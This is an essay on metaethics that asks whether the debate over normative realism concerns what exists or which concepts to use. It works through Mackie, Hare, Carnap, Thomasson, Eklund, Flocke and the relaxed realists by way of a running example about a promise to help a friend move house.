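# Normative realism: is the dispute about ontology or about concepts?

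## What do normative realists and their opponents disagree about?

Normative realism is the view that some claims about what people ought to do, think or feel are true, and that their truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes. Its best-known form, moral realism, is the same view restricted to moral claims. Both belong to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true. The dispute over realism is at least as old as the Greek sophists, and its modern form in English goes back to G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). Philosophers usually treat it as a dispute about ontology, the study of what exists, in which realists believe in normative facts and their opponents do not. Some philosophers instead think the two sides disagree mainly about concepts: what "ought" means, what people use it for, or whether to use it at all.

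### A promise and a better offer

Ana has promised to help her friend Ben move house on Saturday. Then someone offers her a ticket to a concert at the same time, and she would much rather go to that. A mutual friend hears about it and says, "Ana ought to help Ben."

The remark relies on a norm, a standard for what someone ought to do, think or feel. The norm here is roughly "keep your promises unless something serious prevents you". The remark is a normative claim, meaning one about what someone ought to do, what is good, or what there is reason to do. "Ana promised" is not a normative claim, and neither is "people round here despise promise-breakers", although the second is about a norm. An anthropologist could record it without having an opinion about what Ana ought to do on Saturday. Christine Korsgaard, in her Tanner Lectures, says the difference is that ethical standards make claims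 on us: "they command, oblige, recommend, or guide".

The "ought" need not be a moral one. In *Metaethics and the conceptual ethics of normativity*, McPherson and Plunkett (2021) describe someone who thinks that prudence recommends an act and morality forbids it, and who still wonders what to do. Ana may be in that position. She wants to know what she really should do, and much of the recent debate is about claims that answer this question.

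Realism about such claims combines two theses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism* calls existence and independence. The moon exists and is spherical, and it would be so whatever anyone said or thought. Similarly, a realist holds that some normative claims are true, perhaps including "Ana ought to go", and that they are true independently of anyone's attitudes. The independence thesis still allows the truth of a normative claim to depend in some ways on what people think and do. For example, if Ben releases Ana from her promise, it may no longer be true that she ought to go. Realists accept this. A table is square because a carpenter made it square, and that is no reason to be an anti-realist about tables. Realists deny that Ana's obligation, given the promise and the rest of the circumstances, holds only because she, her friends or her society approve of keeping promises.

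Philosophers have also used "realism" for stronger and weaker views than this. *Four Faces of Moral Realism* (Finlay 2007) distinguishes four views called moral realism. The weakest is only that moral claims have truth values that don't depend on attitudes. The strongest adds that morality has authority over people whatever they want.

### Five readings of "Ana ought to go"

Non-naturalists are realists who think the friend has stated a kind of truth that no science studies. Observation can establish that Ana promised and that Ben will otherwise have to carry a sofa three flights by himself. Non-naturalists think it is a further truth that these facts count in favour of going. Derek Parfit holds in *Normativity* (2006) that such truths are irreducibly normative. He thinks we can explain some of them by appeal to others, but soon reach ones for which we have no further explanation.

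Naturalists agree that the claim can be true independently of attitudes, but they see no need for a special class of fact. For example, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, whose view McPherson and Plunkett discuss, hold that a moral word gets its content from a network of connections to clear examples, other moral words, and the motives that go with moral judgments. On their view, the property that fits the network is one that the natural or social sciences could study. In Ana's case, it might be something about how broken promises affect people who rely on each other.

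An error theorist thinks that the friend is trying to state a normative fact and fails, because there are none. On this view, "Ana ought to go" and "Ana ought to take the ticket" are both false. *Mackie's Argument from Queerness for Nihilism* (2018), a set of Harvard University lecture notes, calls it a mistake to infer that she may do as she likes, since the error theorist thinks there are no permissions either.

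Expressivists explain the sentence by the practical attitude behind it. In A. J. Ayer's early version, adding "that was wrong" to a report of a theft is like making the same report in a tone of horror. It shows a feeling and states nothing further. Later versions give subtler accounts of the attitude, and Allan Gibbard takes it to be a state of planning. Constructivists call the sentence true but explain its truth by what follows from the standpoint of an agent, or from a correct procedure of practical reasoning. Finlay finds a closely related idea in Korsgaard and Hilary Putnam, and compares it to musical chairs. The winner is the winner because she was the last one sitting when everyone played properly, and players don't work out how to play by first identifying the winner.

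Naturalists and non-naturalists accept both of the realist's theses. Error theorists and expressivists like Ayer reject the existence thesis. Constructivists accept that there are normative truths but reject the independence thesis, though usually only in part, since many of them want normative truths to be independent of the judgments people actually make.

### Mackie's argument from queerness

The ontological reading of the dispute fits best when the realist's opponent is an error theorist. Jonas Olson notes in *Précis of Moral Error Theory* (2016) that the two typically agree that moral judgments are beliefs and that moral utterances purport to refer to moral facts. They disagree about whether any moral facts exist.

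The classic argument on the error theorist's side comes from J. L. Mackie, in *Ethics* (1977). In its usual reconstruction it has a conceptual premise and an ontological one:

1. If there were moral facts, they would be objectively prescriptive.
2. Nothing in the world is objectively prescriptive.
3. So there are no moral facts.

The Harvard notes compare it to an argument about phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning objects gave off. We know from the concept what phlogiston would have to be like, we investigate and find nothing like that, and we conclude that phlogiston doesn't exist.

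"Objectively prescriptive" needs unpacking. A prescriptive fact gives someone a reason to act. The kind of prescription Mackie has in mind is also categorical, in Kant's sense: Ana cannot escape it by mentioning what she wants. If her boss warns that constant lateness will cost her the job, she can shrug this off by saying that she hates the job. She cannot shrug off the promise by saying that she prefers the concert. And the fact is objective in that it comes before her preferences and choices, and before everyone else's too. Mackie's word for his target is "values", but Selim Berker, in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, points out that he meant it to cover duty and obligation, so Ana's case falls under the argument. (Berker's title announces a larger disagreement with the usual reading of Mackie. The argument is worth having whoever held it.)

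Mackie thinks normative facts would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe", and he describes their strangeness in two ways. The first, from Plato, is that anyone who knows the Good is thereby moved to pursue it. The second, from Samuel Clarke, is that a situation somehow contains a demand for a certain action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* notes that either can hold without the other, and that the second is arguably the more charitable reading. This seems right. A realist can easily give up the claim that knowing what one ought to do always moves one to do it, since people often know what they ought to do and feel no motivation at all. It is much harder for a realist to give up the demand, because without it a normative fact would be just another fact about the situation, like the weather.

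Mackie also argues that if there were demands in the world, we would need a special faculty to detect them, unlike perception or any other ordinary way of finding things out. Calling this faculty "moral intuition" doesn't explain how it works.

Realists have answered both premises. Some naturalists, such as Peter Railton, reject the conceptual one. They hold that moral facts need not give everyone reasons regardless of what they want, so these facts need not be queer. Others accept the conceptual premise but argue that facts which give everyone such reasons do exist. Parfit compares normative truths to truths about what is possible or necessary, which are not empirical either, though few people conclude that there are none. The analogy weakens the charge that normative truths would be unlike anything else. It does less to explain how a truth could contain a demand, because "necessarily, 5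 + 3 = 8" does not require Ana to do anything.

### Hare's two worlds

R. M. Hare doubted that realists and their opponents had anything to argue about. *Nothing Matters* (1972) describes how Hare reassured a young Swiss guest who had become withdrawn after reading Camus and concluding that nothing matters. Hare asked him what people use the word "matters" for, and the student agreed that they use it to express concern. But concern is always somebody's concern, and the student was himself concerned about many things.

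Hare then imagines an objector who grants that people care about things but says that values collapse if the caring is all there is and nothing in the fabric of the world corresponds to it. In reply, Hare asks us to imagine two worlds. Values belong objectively to the fabric of one, and someone has annihilated those values in the other, but people in both go on caring about exactly the same things. In both worlds, Ben waits beside his boxes, the friend says "Ana ought to go", and Ana is torn. Hare asks what the difference between the two worlds is and answers "None whatever".

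Hare has an argument for this besides the challenge. When someone thinks that an act is wrong, the objectivist says they have a moral intuition and the subjectivist says they have an attitude of disapproval. As far as Hare can see, these are two names for one familiar experience. It also doesn't help the objectivist to insist that when two people disagree about Ana, one of them must be mistaken, because calling a judgment mistaken just negates it, and the subjectivist negates judgments too.

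Mackie concedes that people's concerns could be the same with or without objective values, but he thinks this shows only that a view about the status of morality is logically separate from a view within it. He holds that the two worlds still differ, because in only one of them does something "back[] up and validate[]" some of those concerns. He compares Hare to a positivist who says that a world of material objects is no different from a world containing only minds and their ideas, because people might have the same experiences in both, and he concludes that anyone who rejects the positivist's reasoning should reject Hare's.

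As it stands, this will not persuade Hare much. He said that he did not understand "the objectivity of values", and "validates" is hardly clearer to someone with that complaint. But the comparison with positivism does shift the burden to Hare, who needs some reason for treating a difference that no one could experience as no difference. Few philosophers now accept that principle. Mackie's last and most interesting point is that Hare looks only at people who already have their concerns. Suppose that Ana starts out indifferent to her promise and comes to care about it. If objective values exist, she could come to care simply by finding something out, because how things are would control her thinking. If they don't exist, her new concern has to be a new development in her feelings.

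The same behaviour therefore has different explanations in the two worlds, so they differ in more than labels. The realist must also explain how normative facts could control Ana's thinking, and Mackie's point about knowledge calls into question whether they can.

Parfit objects to the thought experiment itself. He argues that if suffering is bad, it is bad in every possible world, just as 5 and 3 make 8 in every possible world. If badness is not a property that suffering could have, then suffering is bad in no possible world. Either way, one of Hare's two worlds is impossible, so our failure to describe a difference between them doesn't show whether the two sides disagree. They disagree about which world is impossible. This is a strong reply for anyone who thinks that basic normative truths are necessary, as most realists do. But it assumes that the objectivist's claim makes sense, which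 Hare disputed.

Hare and Parfit disagree about what the Swiss student got wrong. Hare thought the student had made a mistake about language. Parfit thinks he understood the word "matters" well enough but was mistaken about the world, since some things, such as suffering, do matter. Guy Kahane, in *If Nothing Matters*, points out a third possibility, which he credits to Mackie. Parfit could be right about the language and Hare about the world, in which case the student was correct.

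### Four ways for the dispute to be about concepts

Hare kept to his view in a later lecture, *Objective Prescriptions*, where he said that "ontological" ways of putting the dispute lead only to an enquiry into the meanings of moral words. But "the dispute is about concepts" can mean at least four things, and an argument for one of them may not support the others.

The *triviality claim* is that questions about whether norms or normative facts exist become trivial once we have fixed our concepts. If the rules for "ought" let us infer "Ana ought to go" from an unexcused promise, then there is something that Ana ought to do, and no deeper question about existence remains. Rudolf Carnap gave the general idea its best-known form, and Hare comes close to it when he says that all ontology comes down to the meaning of "exists". An obvious worry is that people had rules for applying the word "witch",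 and those rules did not bring any witches into being. Hare raises this example himself and answers that "wrong", unlike "witch", never had the function of picking out a property. That may be right, but the triviality claim then depends on a claim about what the word "wrong" is for.

The *function claim* is that the parties differ over what normative concepts are for. Korsgaard (2008), in *Realism and Constructivism in Twentieth Century Moral Philosophy*, traces realism to the belief that all concepts have the function of describing reality. Her constructivist alternative is that a normative concept refers, roughly, to the solution of a practical problem. There are at least three views of what Ana does if she accepts that she ought to go. On the realist's fact view, she recognises a fact. On Gibbard's plan view, she is in a state of planning. On the law view, which Korsgaard develops from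 Kant, she is under a law that agents give to themselves and one another. This difference can matter for ontology, since a concept that isn't meant to describe can still serve its purpose if there is no fact for it to describe. But agreeing that "ought" guides action would not settle the matter, since, as Mackie observes, the main European tradition since Plato has taken values to be both objective and action-guiding.

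According to the *meaning claim*, the parties are using the same words in different senses. Parfit suspects something like this when he says that there is a use of "matters" that Hare does not understand. The word "realism" can also be used in different senses. In *Defining Moral Realism*, Foster and Schroeder (2022) imagine two people who both accept that "wrong" is synonymous with "fails to maximize happiness". One says that this makes moral realism true, the other reserves the name for something more demanding, and so far they have no disagreement. The meaning claim is hard to reconcile with the function claim, because people who dispute what the concept of "ought" is for must be talking about the same concept, and they are not if they mean different things by the word.

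Finally, according to the *choice claim*, the parties disagree about which concepts to use. McPherson and Plunkett distinguish explaining the normative concepts we have from saying which ones we should have, and they call the second task conceptual ethics. Jackson and Pettit are trying to explain actual moral thought. Railton offers "reforming" definitions, so showing that ordinary speakers mean something else by "morality" does not by itself refute him. The choice claim and the meaning claim can both be true. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) argue that a dispute between people who mean different things can reflect a real disagreement about which of the competing concepts to use.

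In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, Eklund (2026) considers an alternative normative concept, "ought*", that guides action as "ought" does but applies to different acts. Suppose Ana ought to help Ben but ought* to take the ticket. Which of the two concepts she should follow is a normative question, and a realist will want to know whether it has a true answer that does not depend on anyone's attitudes.

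## Can choosing a language settle whether norms exist?

If the triviality claim is right, realists and error theorists have been arguing about a question that any competent speaker can answer. The idea comes from Rudolf Carnap's *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), a paper about numbers and other abstract objects. Some of Carnap's fellow empiricists were unhappy that his work on meaning referred so freely to numbers, properties and propositions, which nobody can observe. He answered that people can use a language with words for such things without accepting a Platonic doctrine about their reality. If he is right about numbers, something similar might hold for reasons and obligations.

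### Carnap's frameworks

To talk about a new kind of entity, people need new forms of expression and rules for using them. Carnap calls such a system a framework. Accepting a framework means accepting "rules for forming statements and for testing, accepting, or rejecting them". People must introduce a general term for the new kind, such as "number", which lets them say that five is a number. They must also introduce variables that range over the new entities, which lets them say that there is an *n* such that *n* is prime and greater than a hundred.

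Internal questions are questions people ask within a framework. In the everyday framework of things, for example, we answer "Is there a white piece of paper on my desk?" by looking. In the framework of numbers, we answer "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" by logic. Carnap thinks the answer follows from the rules for number words alone, which makes it analytic.

"Are there numbers?" can be an internal question as well, and then it has a very short answer:

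1. Five is a number.
2. So there is an *n* such that *n* is a number.
3. So there are numbers.

The premise is analytic, so the conclusion is too. Carnap also thinks the conclusion is trivial, since it shows only that the framework is not empty. Nobody who understood the question this way would seriously consider answering no.

Philosophers have nevertheless argued at length about whether numbers exist, so they presumably have some other question in mind. Carnap imagines them replying that they mean a question "prior to the acceptance of the new framework". They want to know whether numbers are real, because they think we have the right to talk about numbers only if they are. This is an external question, and Carnap thinks that nobody has given it any factual content. He imagines a philosopher who believes that numbers are real entities arguing with one who denies it, and says he cannot think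 of any evidence that both would regard as relevant.

Carnap thinks the remaining question is the practical one of whether to adopt the language of numbers. A decision to adopt it is not an assertion, so it is neither true nor false, but it can be more or less useful. For example, physicists use real numbers as coordinates. The result of any measurement is a rational number, so a physics that used only rational coordinates would not conflict with any experiment. But the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 is √2, which is irrational, so this restriction would make geometry very complicated. That is a good reason for physicists to choose the real numbers, but Carnap would not call it evidence that the real numbers exist. He accepts that there are facts about how well a language serves its purpose, but they are matters of degree, so "real or not?" is a poor way to ask about them.

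Carnap can also deal with the worry about witches, because he says that a superstition or myth is a false internal statement. Someone who believes in witches makes a claim within the framework of things, where we know how to check it, and the claim is false. For norms, we need to know whether "there are reasons" is more like "there are numbers" or "there are witches".

### From a promise to the existence of reasons

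It is easy enough to sketch a framework for reasons. We add the general term "reason", sentences of the form "that *p* is a reason for X to do A", and variables that range over reasons. Then we argue:

1. That she promised is a reason for Ana to help Ben.
2. So there is something that is a reason for Ana to help Ben.
3. So there are reasons.

If someone asks whether there are *really* reasons, we can ask what they mean. Internally the answer is yes. Externally, they can only be asking whether we should go on talking about reasons. (The philosopher T. M. Scanlon defends a more careful relative of this view, on which each domain of thought settles its own existence questions.)

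Carnap did not treat morality this way. He held that value statements are noncognitive, so he would not have accepted that the premise about Ana's reason is true. In *Carnap's Noncognitivism*, Damböck traces this view to the Vienna Circle's criterion of meaning, which says that a statement has cognitive meaning only if observation can verify or falsify it, or logic shows that it is true or false. Value statements pass neither test. They express attitudes, and considered value statements express what Carnap called a "pure optative", roughly a wish that remains once someone has taken all the relevant facts into account. Carnap thought it logically possible for two people to share all their beliefs, reason perfectly, and still differ in such an attitude. Ana and her friend might agree about the promise, the sofa and how Ben will feel, and disagree only about whether she ought to go. According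 to Carnap, neither need be making a mistake.

Damböck finds an early source for this in Carnap's grandfather, the educator Friedrich Wilhelm Dörpfeld, who taught that moral judgments rest on the feelings of an impartial observer, not on proof. Dörpfeld expected impartial people to agree because they would all be listening to the same God, while Carnap thought they might or might not agree.

Carnap held that choices of framework, like value statements, are noncognitive, but he did not treat the two as equivalent. Scientists can try out a framework and find it fruitful, but they have no comparable way to test a value.

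Even without his view of morality, Carnap's account of frameworks leaves little room for the premise about Ana. He says internal questions are either empirical or logical. Observation can show that Ana promised, but it doesn't obviously show that this counts in favour of going, and logic doesn't seem to either. We could add a rule to the framework, "if X has promised to do A, that is a reason for X to do A". The premise would then follow from the rule and the fact that Ana promised. But other people could write a framework without that rule, and learning that her promise is a reason in one framework and not in the other wouldn't help Ana. She would want to know which framework to use in deciding what to do on Saturday, which is very close to the question she began with.

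### Thomasson's easy ontology

Amie Thomasson has developed Carnap's idea into a general view that she calls easy ontology. She doesn't need invented languages, because she thinks that ordinary speakers already have the rules they need. In *Ontology Made Easy* (2015) she proposes a rule for the word "exist":

Ks exist if and only if the application conditions actually associated with "K" are fulfilled.

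Application conditions are rules for using a word that speakers master as they learn it. In *Easy Ontology*, Thomasson describes an easy argument as one that starts from an uncontroversial truth, adds a conceptual truth, and ends with a claim about what exists. Flocke and Ritchie (2022) give an example in *No "Easy" Answers to Ontological Category Questions*: May was born on a Monday, so May's birth occurred on a Monday, so there is an event, May's birth. Thomasson's rule also correctly implies that there are no witches, since nothing meets the application conditions of "witch".

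Thomasson (2024), in *Should Ontology Be Explanatory?*, argues from how speakers react that such inferences hold in virtue of meaning. If someone says "the house is red, but it has no door", we may doubt or disbelieve them, but if they say "the house is red, but it doesn't have the property of redness", we don't know what to make of it. It is also odd to say that the house is red, so it *probably* has the property of redness, whereas "probably" is fine when one thing is merely evidence for another.

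We can apply these tests to Ana. "That she promised is a reason for her to go, but there are no reasons" is as bewildering as the remark about redness, so the step from Ana's reason to the existence of reasons does look easy. But "Ana promised, but that is no reason for her to go" may sound callous, yet we understand it and know how to argue with it. If we suspect that someone bullied her into promising, we can also say that she promised, so she probably has a reason to go. The step from the promise to the reason is therefore not easy by Thomasson's own tests, and the argument needs either that step or a premise that already mentions a reason.

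An error theorist will not grant such a premise. They accept that Ana promised but deny that this is a reason for her to do anything, in the sense of "reason" that matters to the debate. The case of numbers is different. Hardly anyone rejects "five is a number" except some philosophers who deny that numbers exist, and even they can agree that there are five boxes in Ben's hall. They dispute the inference from the five boxes to the existence of a number. The error theorist accepts the inference from Ana's having a reason to the existence of reasons, but thinks its premise is false.

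If "promise" is itself a normative word, then anyone who says that Ana promised has already admitted that she has a reason. An error theorist can deny that Ana promised in that sense, while accepting that she uttered some words and that Ben is now counting on her.

Thomasson's rule helps to locate the dispute but doesn't resolve it. We can use it to ask what the application conditions of "reason" are. If an unexcused promise is enough to meet them, there are certainly reasons, but the error theorist will say that "reason" now refers to something Ana could ignore without making a mistake. If the conditions require that something really counts in favour of an act, the word means what Ana wants it to mean, but the two sides disagree about whether anything meets them.

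### Objections to easy arguments

Thomasson lists three objections that other philosophers have made to easy arguments, which apply even when everyone accepts the premises. Some, following W. V. Quine, deny that any inferences hold in virtue of meaning. Others say that it would take something like magic for such an inference to yield an object that the premise did not mention. The third, the "bad company" objection, is that inferences of the same form can lead to contradictions or conflict with known facts. Thomasson replies that without easy inferences it is hard to see how we could learn words for properties and numbers or come to know about them.

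Matti Eklund, reviewing her book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, raises a more modest difficulty, which may be the most serious one for anyone using easy arguments against Mackie. Eklund grants that competence with a language gives speakers some right to make the inferences, but he thinks other evidence can defeat it. If a philosopher with an excellent record tells you that there are no properties, you might have good reason to believe that the house is red and not to believe that it has the property of redness. If so, traditional metaphysical arguments are as relevant as ever. The argument from queerness is one such argument, so a realist would still have to answer it.

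Eklund also questions Thomasson's claim that empirical and conceptual work can answer every well-formed question about existence. That sounds close to verificationism, which she says she does not accept. He notes that some people take moral knowledge to be neither empirical nor conceptual. Non-naturalists like Parfit hold this view, and easy ontology gives no argument against it.

Flocke and Ritchie allow, for the sake of argument, that many existence questions have easy answers. They point out that ontologists also ask category questions, which are about what kinds of things there are and how the kinds are related. For example, Donald Davidson and Jaegwon Kim agreed that there are events, but Kim took each event to be an instance of a property and Davidson did not. We can't settle their disagreement by noting that May was born on a Monday. Flocke and Ritchie expect Thomasson to say that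 category questions have no answers and that we should ask instead which concepts to use.

Naturalists and non-naturalists agree that there are reasons, so they disagree about a category question. If Flocke and Ritchie are right, an easy argument for the existence of reasons does not settle that disagreement. If Thomasson's expected reply is right, the disagreement is replaced by one about which concepts to use, which is the subject of the choice claim.

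Easy ontology does give realists a defence against the objection that normative facts explain nothing. Thomasson thinks that explanatory power is the right test for mice in the pantry, which we posit to explain the droppings and the holes in the food packets, but not for things that we introduce by redundant inferences. Saying that a house has the property of redness doesn't explain why it is red, just as saying that poppies have a "dormitive virtue" doesn't explain why they make us sleepy. By the same reasoning, if "it is a fact that Ana ought to go" just restates "Ana ought to go", we shouldn't expect the fact to explain anything. But this defence makes it hard to see how such a fact could control Ana's thinking in the way that Mackie expected of objective values.

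### Eklund's dilemma

A more basic problem for Carnap's approach is that "framework" might mean two very different things. Eklund (2013) sets out both in *Carnap's Metaontology*.

If a framework is just a language, or part of one, then whether a sentence is true trivially depends on the framework, since the same words can mean different things in different languages. "There are numbers" is true in a language where it means that everything is identical to itself, but this shows nothing about numbers. Eklund points out in *Carnap, Language Pluralism, and Rationality* that we could start using "leg" so that it also applies to tails. We could then truly say "dogs have five legs", but we would not be saying that dogs have five legs. Likewise, a community could adopt a language in which "Ana has a reason to go" is true because it means that Ana has feet, but this would not give her a reason to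 go.

Alternatively, a framework may be more like a perspective, so that the same claim can be true relative to one framework and false relative to another. The choice of framework then makes a real difference, but this is a form of relativism, which needs its own defence. Eklund compares it to moral relativism, the view that moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a culture or something similar. This is only a comparison when the claims are about numbers, but when they are about norms, the view is moral relativism itself, or an extension of it to all norms. A realist who relies on such frameworks has therefore given up the view they wanted to defend.

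Eklund thinks Carnap meant the first thing. Carnap speaks of the "thing language", and he never says that any truth is merely relative to a framework. Eklund suggests that on this reading Carnap may be accusing ontologists of asking a confused question. Suppose we discover that "there are numbers" is true in my language and false in yours. If I then ask whether there are numbers *language-independently*, it isn't clear what I could be asking. But somebody would have to show that ontologists do ask this, and error theorists seem not to. They speak the same English as Ana's friend and say what the friend said is false.

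Carnap had other resources, and Eklund (2016), in *Carnap's Legacy for the Contemporary Metaontological Debate*, describes one that does not depend on frameworks. Carnap thought that analytic truths demand nothing of the world, so if "there are numbers" is analytic, it makes no sense to investigate whether the world satisfies it. That might work for numbers, but it would be odd for a normative realist to say the same of Ana's reason, which is supposed to make a demand on Ana. *Carnap's epistemological critique of metaphysics* (2018) finds no argument in the 1950 paper for dismissing metaphysics, and traces Carnap's dismissal of it to a 1928 work that assumes verificationism. If that is right, the dismissal of external questions rests on the same kind of principle that Mackie accused Hare of relying on.

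### Broughton's reply

Broughton (2021), in *Carnapian frameworks*, thinks the dilemma leaves out what Carnap had in mind. Broughton takes Eklund to identify frameworks with natural languages such as English, and gives three reasons against this. Carnap writes constantly of *constructing* frameworks and introducing variables into them, but nobody describes English that way. He treats the question of which framework to adopt as external, but we can ask that question in English, so it would be internal if English were a framework. And he calls some sentences of the number framework analytic, although he held that only a language with explicitly formulated rules has analytic sentences.

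On Broughton's reading, a framework is a formal language with a syntax, a semantics and a theory of confirmation. Building one is part of what Carnap called explication, in which a philosopher offers a precise replacement for an unclear piece of ordinary language that scientists may find more useful. A question is internal if we can translate it straightforwardly into a sentence of some framework, and external otherwise.

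Eklund (2023), in *Carnapian Frameworks Revisited*, replies that he never said frameworks had to be natural languages, and that his argument works for languages of any kind. He concedes that he needed a better account of the practical questions. He now suggests that a philosopher can say "Are there space-time points?" and mean to ask whether we should adopt a language for them, even though that is not the sentence's literal meaning.

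Broughton gives a convincing picture of what Carnap was doing, but it does not much help someone who wants to know whether there are reasons. A logician could construct a system in which unexcused promises are reasons, and another in which they are not. Each would have clear rules and a clear answer to "Is Ana's promise a reason?" But the realist and the error theorist would both say they were asking about the word "reason" as Ana uses it. A Carnapian can reply that Ana's word is too unclear for the question to have an answer, but this is a substantial claim about normative language and would need an argument.

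### Flocke's expressivist reading

In *Carnap's Noncognitivism about Ontology*, Vera Flocke (2020) takes frameworks to be systems of rules for assessing statements. She distinguishes two kinds of external statement. *Purely* external statements have nothing to do with any framework. *Pragmatic* external statements concern which framework to adopt, and Flocke argues that they express noncognitive states of mind. Someone who says "numbers exist" in the pragmatic external sense expresses a disposition to use only rules according to which numbers exist.

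In *Ontological Expressivism*, Flocke develops a similar view and illustrates it with two teaching assistants, Alyssa and Brianna, who are marking exams. Cameron has 95 points, and Alyssa says "Cameron achieved an A". If the two have already agreed on a grading scale, she is expressing a belief about what the scale implies. If they have not, she is endorsing a scale on which 95 points earn an A, and Brianna can disagree with her even though they have no established scale to consult. Flocke thinks that arguments about the existence of numbers are often like this, which would explain why the disagreement seems genuine but nobody can find a way to settle it.

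Flocke models this view on Allan Gibbard's norm-expressivism, on which someone who says murder is wrong expresses their acceptance of a norm that prohibits it. She understands accepting a norm as a disposition to assess claims in a certain way. A utilitarian, for example, is disposed to count murder as wrong if and only if they think it never maximises utility. On her view, Carnap's external statements work much as moral statements do on an expressivist theory.

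Eklund doubts that Carnap held this view, and he also objects to the view itself. My decision to use "snow is white" to mean that snow is white may well be noncognitive, but whether snow is white is still a factual matter. So even if a decision to talk about reasons expresses an attitude, it doesn't follow that claims about reasons do.

Suppose Flocke's account is right about numbers, and we extend it to reasons. When the realist says "there are reasons" and the error theorist says "there are none", they express dispositions to follow different rules, and no fact settles which rules to follow. This would explain how the external question can be worth arguing about without being a question of fact. But the explanation applies an expressivist theory of norms to the rules for talking about reasons. A realist will reply that adopting those rules is something we do, and that there can be a truth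 about whether we ought to do it, just as there can be about whether Ana ought to go. Carnap avoided this reply because he already held that claims about what we ought to do are neither true nor false. Anyone who defends frameworks in Flocke's way also needs some such theory of norms, and so cannot use frameworks to show that the dispute over normative realism is trivial.

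## Can there be moral truths that make no claim on ontology?

Relaxed realists, also known as quietists, are non-naturalists, but they hold that moral truths involve no weighty claim about what exists. They want to keep disputes about existence out of ethics, much as Carnap hoped to keep them out of mathematics, but he treated such disputes as decisions about language and they don't treat anything as a decision. If they are right, moral truth does not require what Mackie looked for in the world.

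The best-known relaxed realists are Ronald Dworkin, T. M. Scanlon, Derek Parfit and Matthew Kramer. Akhlaghi-Ghaffarokh (2021), in *Anything but Quiet*, doubts that any informative description covers everyone called a relaxed realist, and their views differ a good deal. The main thing they share is an order of explanation.

### Truths before properties

"The rose is red" is true because there is a rose and it is red, not the other way around. Traditional non-naturalists think moral truths work the same way. On their view, "Ana's act is right" is true because her act has a special property, rightness, and a general moral principle is true because some fact ties rightness to other properties.

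According to *Avoiding Moral Commitment*, which defends a version of relaxed realism, relaxed realists think that rightness exists as a property only because some claims about what is right are true. On this view, we find out which claims are true by moral reasoning. We can then speak of a property of rightness, but it does not explain anything. So a philosopher might reject utilitarianism because it gives too little weight to justice, but should not reject it because physics describes no such property.

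Scanlon thinks it is confused to ask what makes the basic moral truths true if one wants an answer that doesn't mention reasons. The New York Review of Books illustrates this with a driver whose circumstances count in favour of turning the wheel. We can often derive a particular reason from a more general one, but nothing outside the normative makes it true that there is a reason. For example, Ana's reason to go follows from a general truth about promises and the fact that she made one. Whether she made one depends on what happened, but the relaxed realist's claim is about the general truth.

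### Objectivity as a moral question

Dworkin argued in 1996 that there is no "Archimedean standpoint" outside morality from which to judge whether moral properties exist, and that only moral reasons can justify accepting or rejecting the claim that they do. Suppose an error theorist tells Ana that there are no moral facts, and she asks whether this means she may go to the concert on Saturday. If it does, the error theorist is making a moral claim and needs moral grounds for it. If it has no bearing on what she may do, it is hard to see what the error theorist has denied.

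The error theorist can answer that people can deny a claim without taking part in the practice it comes from. Someone who rejects astrology denies that the stars favour Ana's going to the concert, but they aren't predicting that the stars oppose it or making any other astrological claim. Dworkin therefore needs to explain why morality is different. One plausible difference is that astrologers make checkable claims about how planets affect people's lives, while basic moral claims don't seem to be about what causes what. But this is a claim about the nature of morality and astrology, and no moral argument establishes it.

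Kramer goes further and treats moral realism itself as a moral doctrine. In *Metasemantics, Moral Realism and Moral Doctrines*, Tiefensee identifies two theses in this position. The first is that questions about whether there are moral facts, what they depend on and how we know them are moral questions. The second is that the answers favour realism: there are moral facts, they don't depend on our minds, and we know some of them.

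Suppose everyone, including Ana, came to think that breaking promises was fine. The claim that she would still owe Ben her help with the sofa is a moral judgment about an imaginary case. For Kramer, people are making this kind of judgment when they call her obligation independent of anyone's attitudes. Minimalism supports his view, because if calling it a fact that Ana ought to go is just another way of asserting that she ought to go, then only a moral argument could show that the fact exists.

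Kramer does not think that all of metaethics is ethics. He leaves the study of what people do with moral language to ordinary philosophy, and he says that expressivist work of this kind is compatible with his realism. Tiefensee would count slightly less of metaethics as ethics. Kramer agrees with Dworkin that whether moral judgments can be true or false is "a substantive moral issue", whereas she thinks we explain it by looking at how moral words work. She seems right, since a linguist who gives a single account of "ought" for "Ana ought to go" and "the train ought to be here by now" isn't taking a moral position.

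### Parfit's non-ontological sense of "exist"

Parfit admits that there are normative properties but distinguishes several senses of "exist". He thinks that normative properties, like numbers, exist only in a "non-ontological" sense, neither in space and time nor in some other realm. Saying that Ana's promise has the property of being a reason adds nothing to saying that it is a reason. He also thinks that if nothing had ever existed, two and two would still have made four and there would still have been reasons to avoid suffering.

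Many readers have found this baffling, and some have suspected that the special sense of "exist" is there only to protect Parfit from objections like Mackie's. Akhlaghi-Ghaffarokh uses truthmakers to make this suspicion precise. A truthmaker is something in the world that explains why a claim is true, as the rose's being red explains why "the rose is red" is true. Philosophers who use this idea accuse some opponents of ontological cheating. For instance, presentists believe that only present things exist, but most of them also accept that Caesar crossed the Rubicon. Nothing that exists now seems able to make that true, so presentists appear to accept a truth without a truthmaker. Parfit seems open to the same charge, because he accepts that there is a reason to avoid suffering but refuses to add anything to his ontology that would make this true.

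The best defence of Parfit's view is to deny that every truth needs a truthmaker. Saying that reasons exist in the non-ontological sense then means that there are truths about reasons which nothing in the world makes true. This reading explains why Parfit thought discoveries about what exists could not count against these truths. It also separates him from the error theorist, who denies that there are any such truths.

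But Parfit then needs a reason for still requiring a truthmaker for "the rose is red". If truths about reasons don't need truthmakers, a presentist may claim that truths about Caesar don't either. Akhlaghi-Ghaffarokh suggests exempting necessary truths, in a view called normative trivialism. The rose could have been white, so "the rose is red" requires the world to be a certain way. A necessary truth is true however the world is, so it requires nothing of the world. Most realists think that basic normative truths are necessary.

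A truth can require Ana to do something without requiring anything to exist, because these are different kinds of requirement. This may sound odd, but a more serious limitation of normative trivialism is that an error theorist can use the same principle. If it is a necessary truth that nothing is ever a reason for anything, then that truth requires nothing of the world either. Normative trivialism explains how Parfit's basic claims could be true without truthmakers, but it gives us no reason to think they are true.

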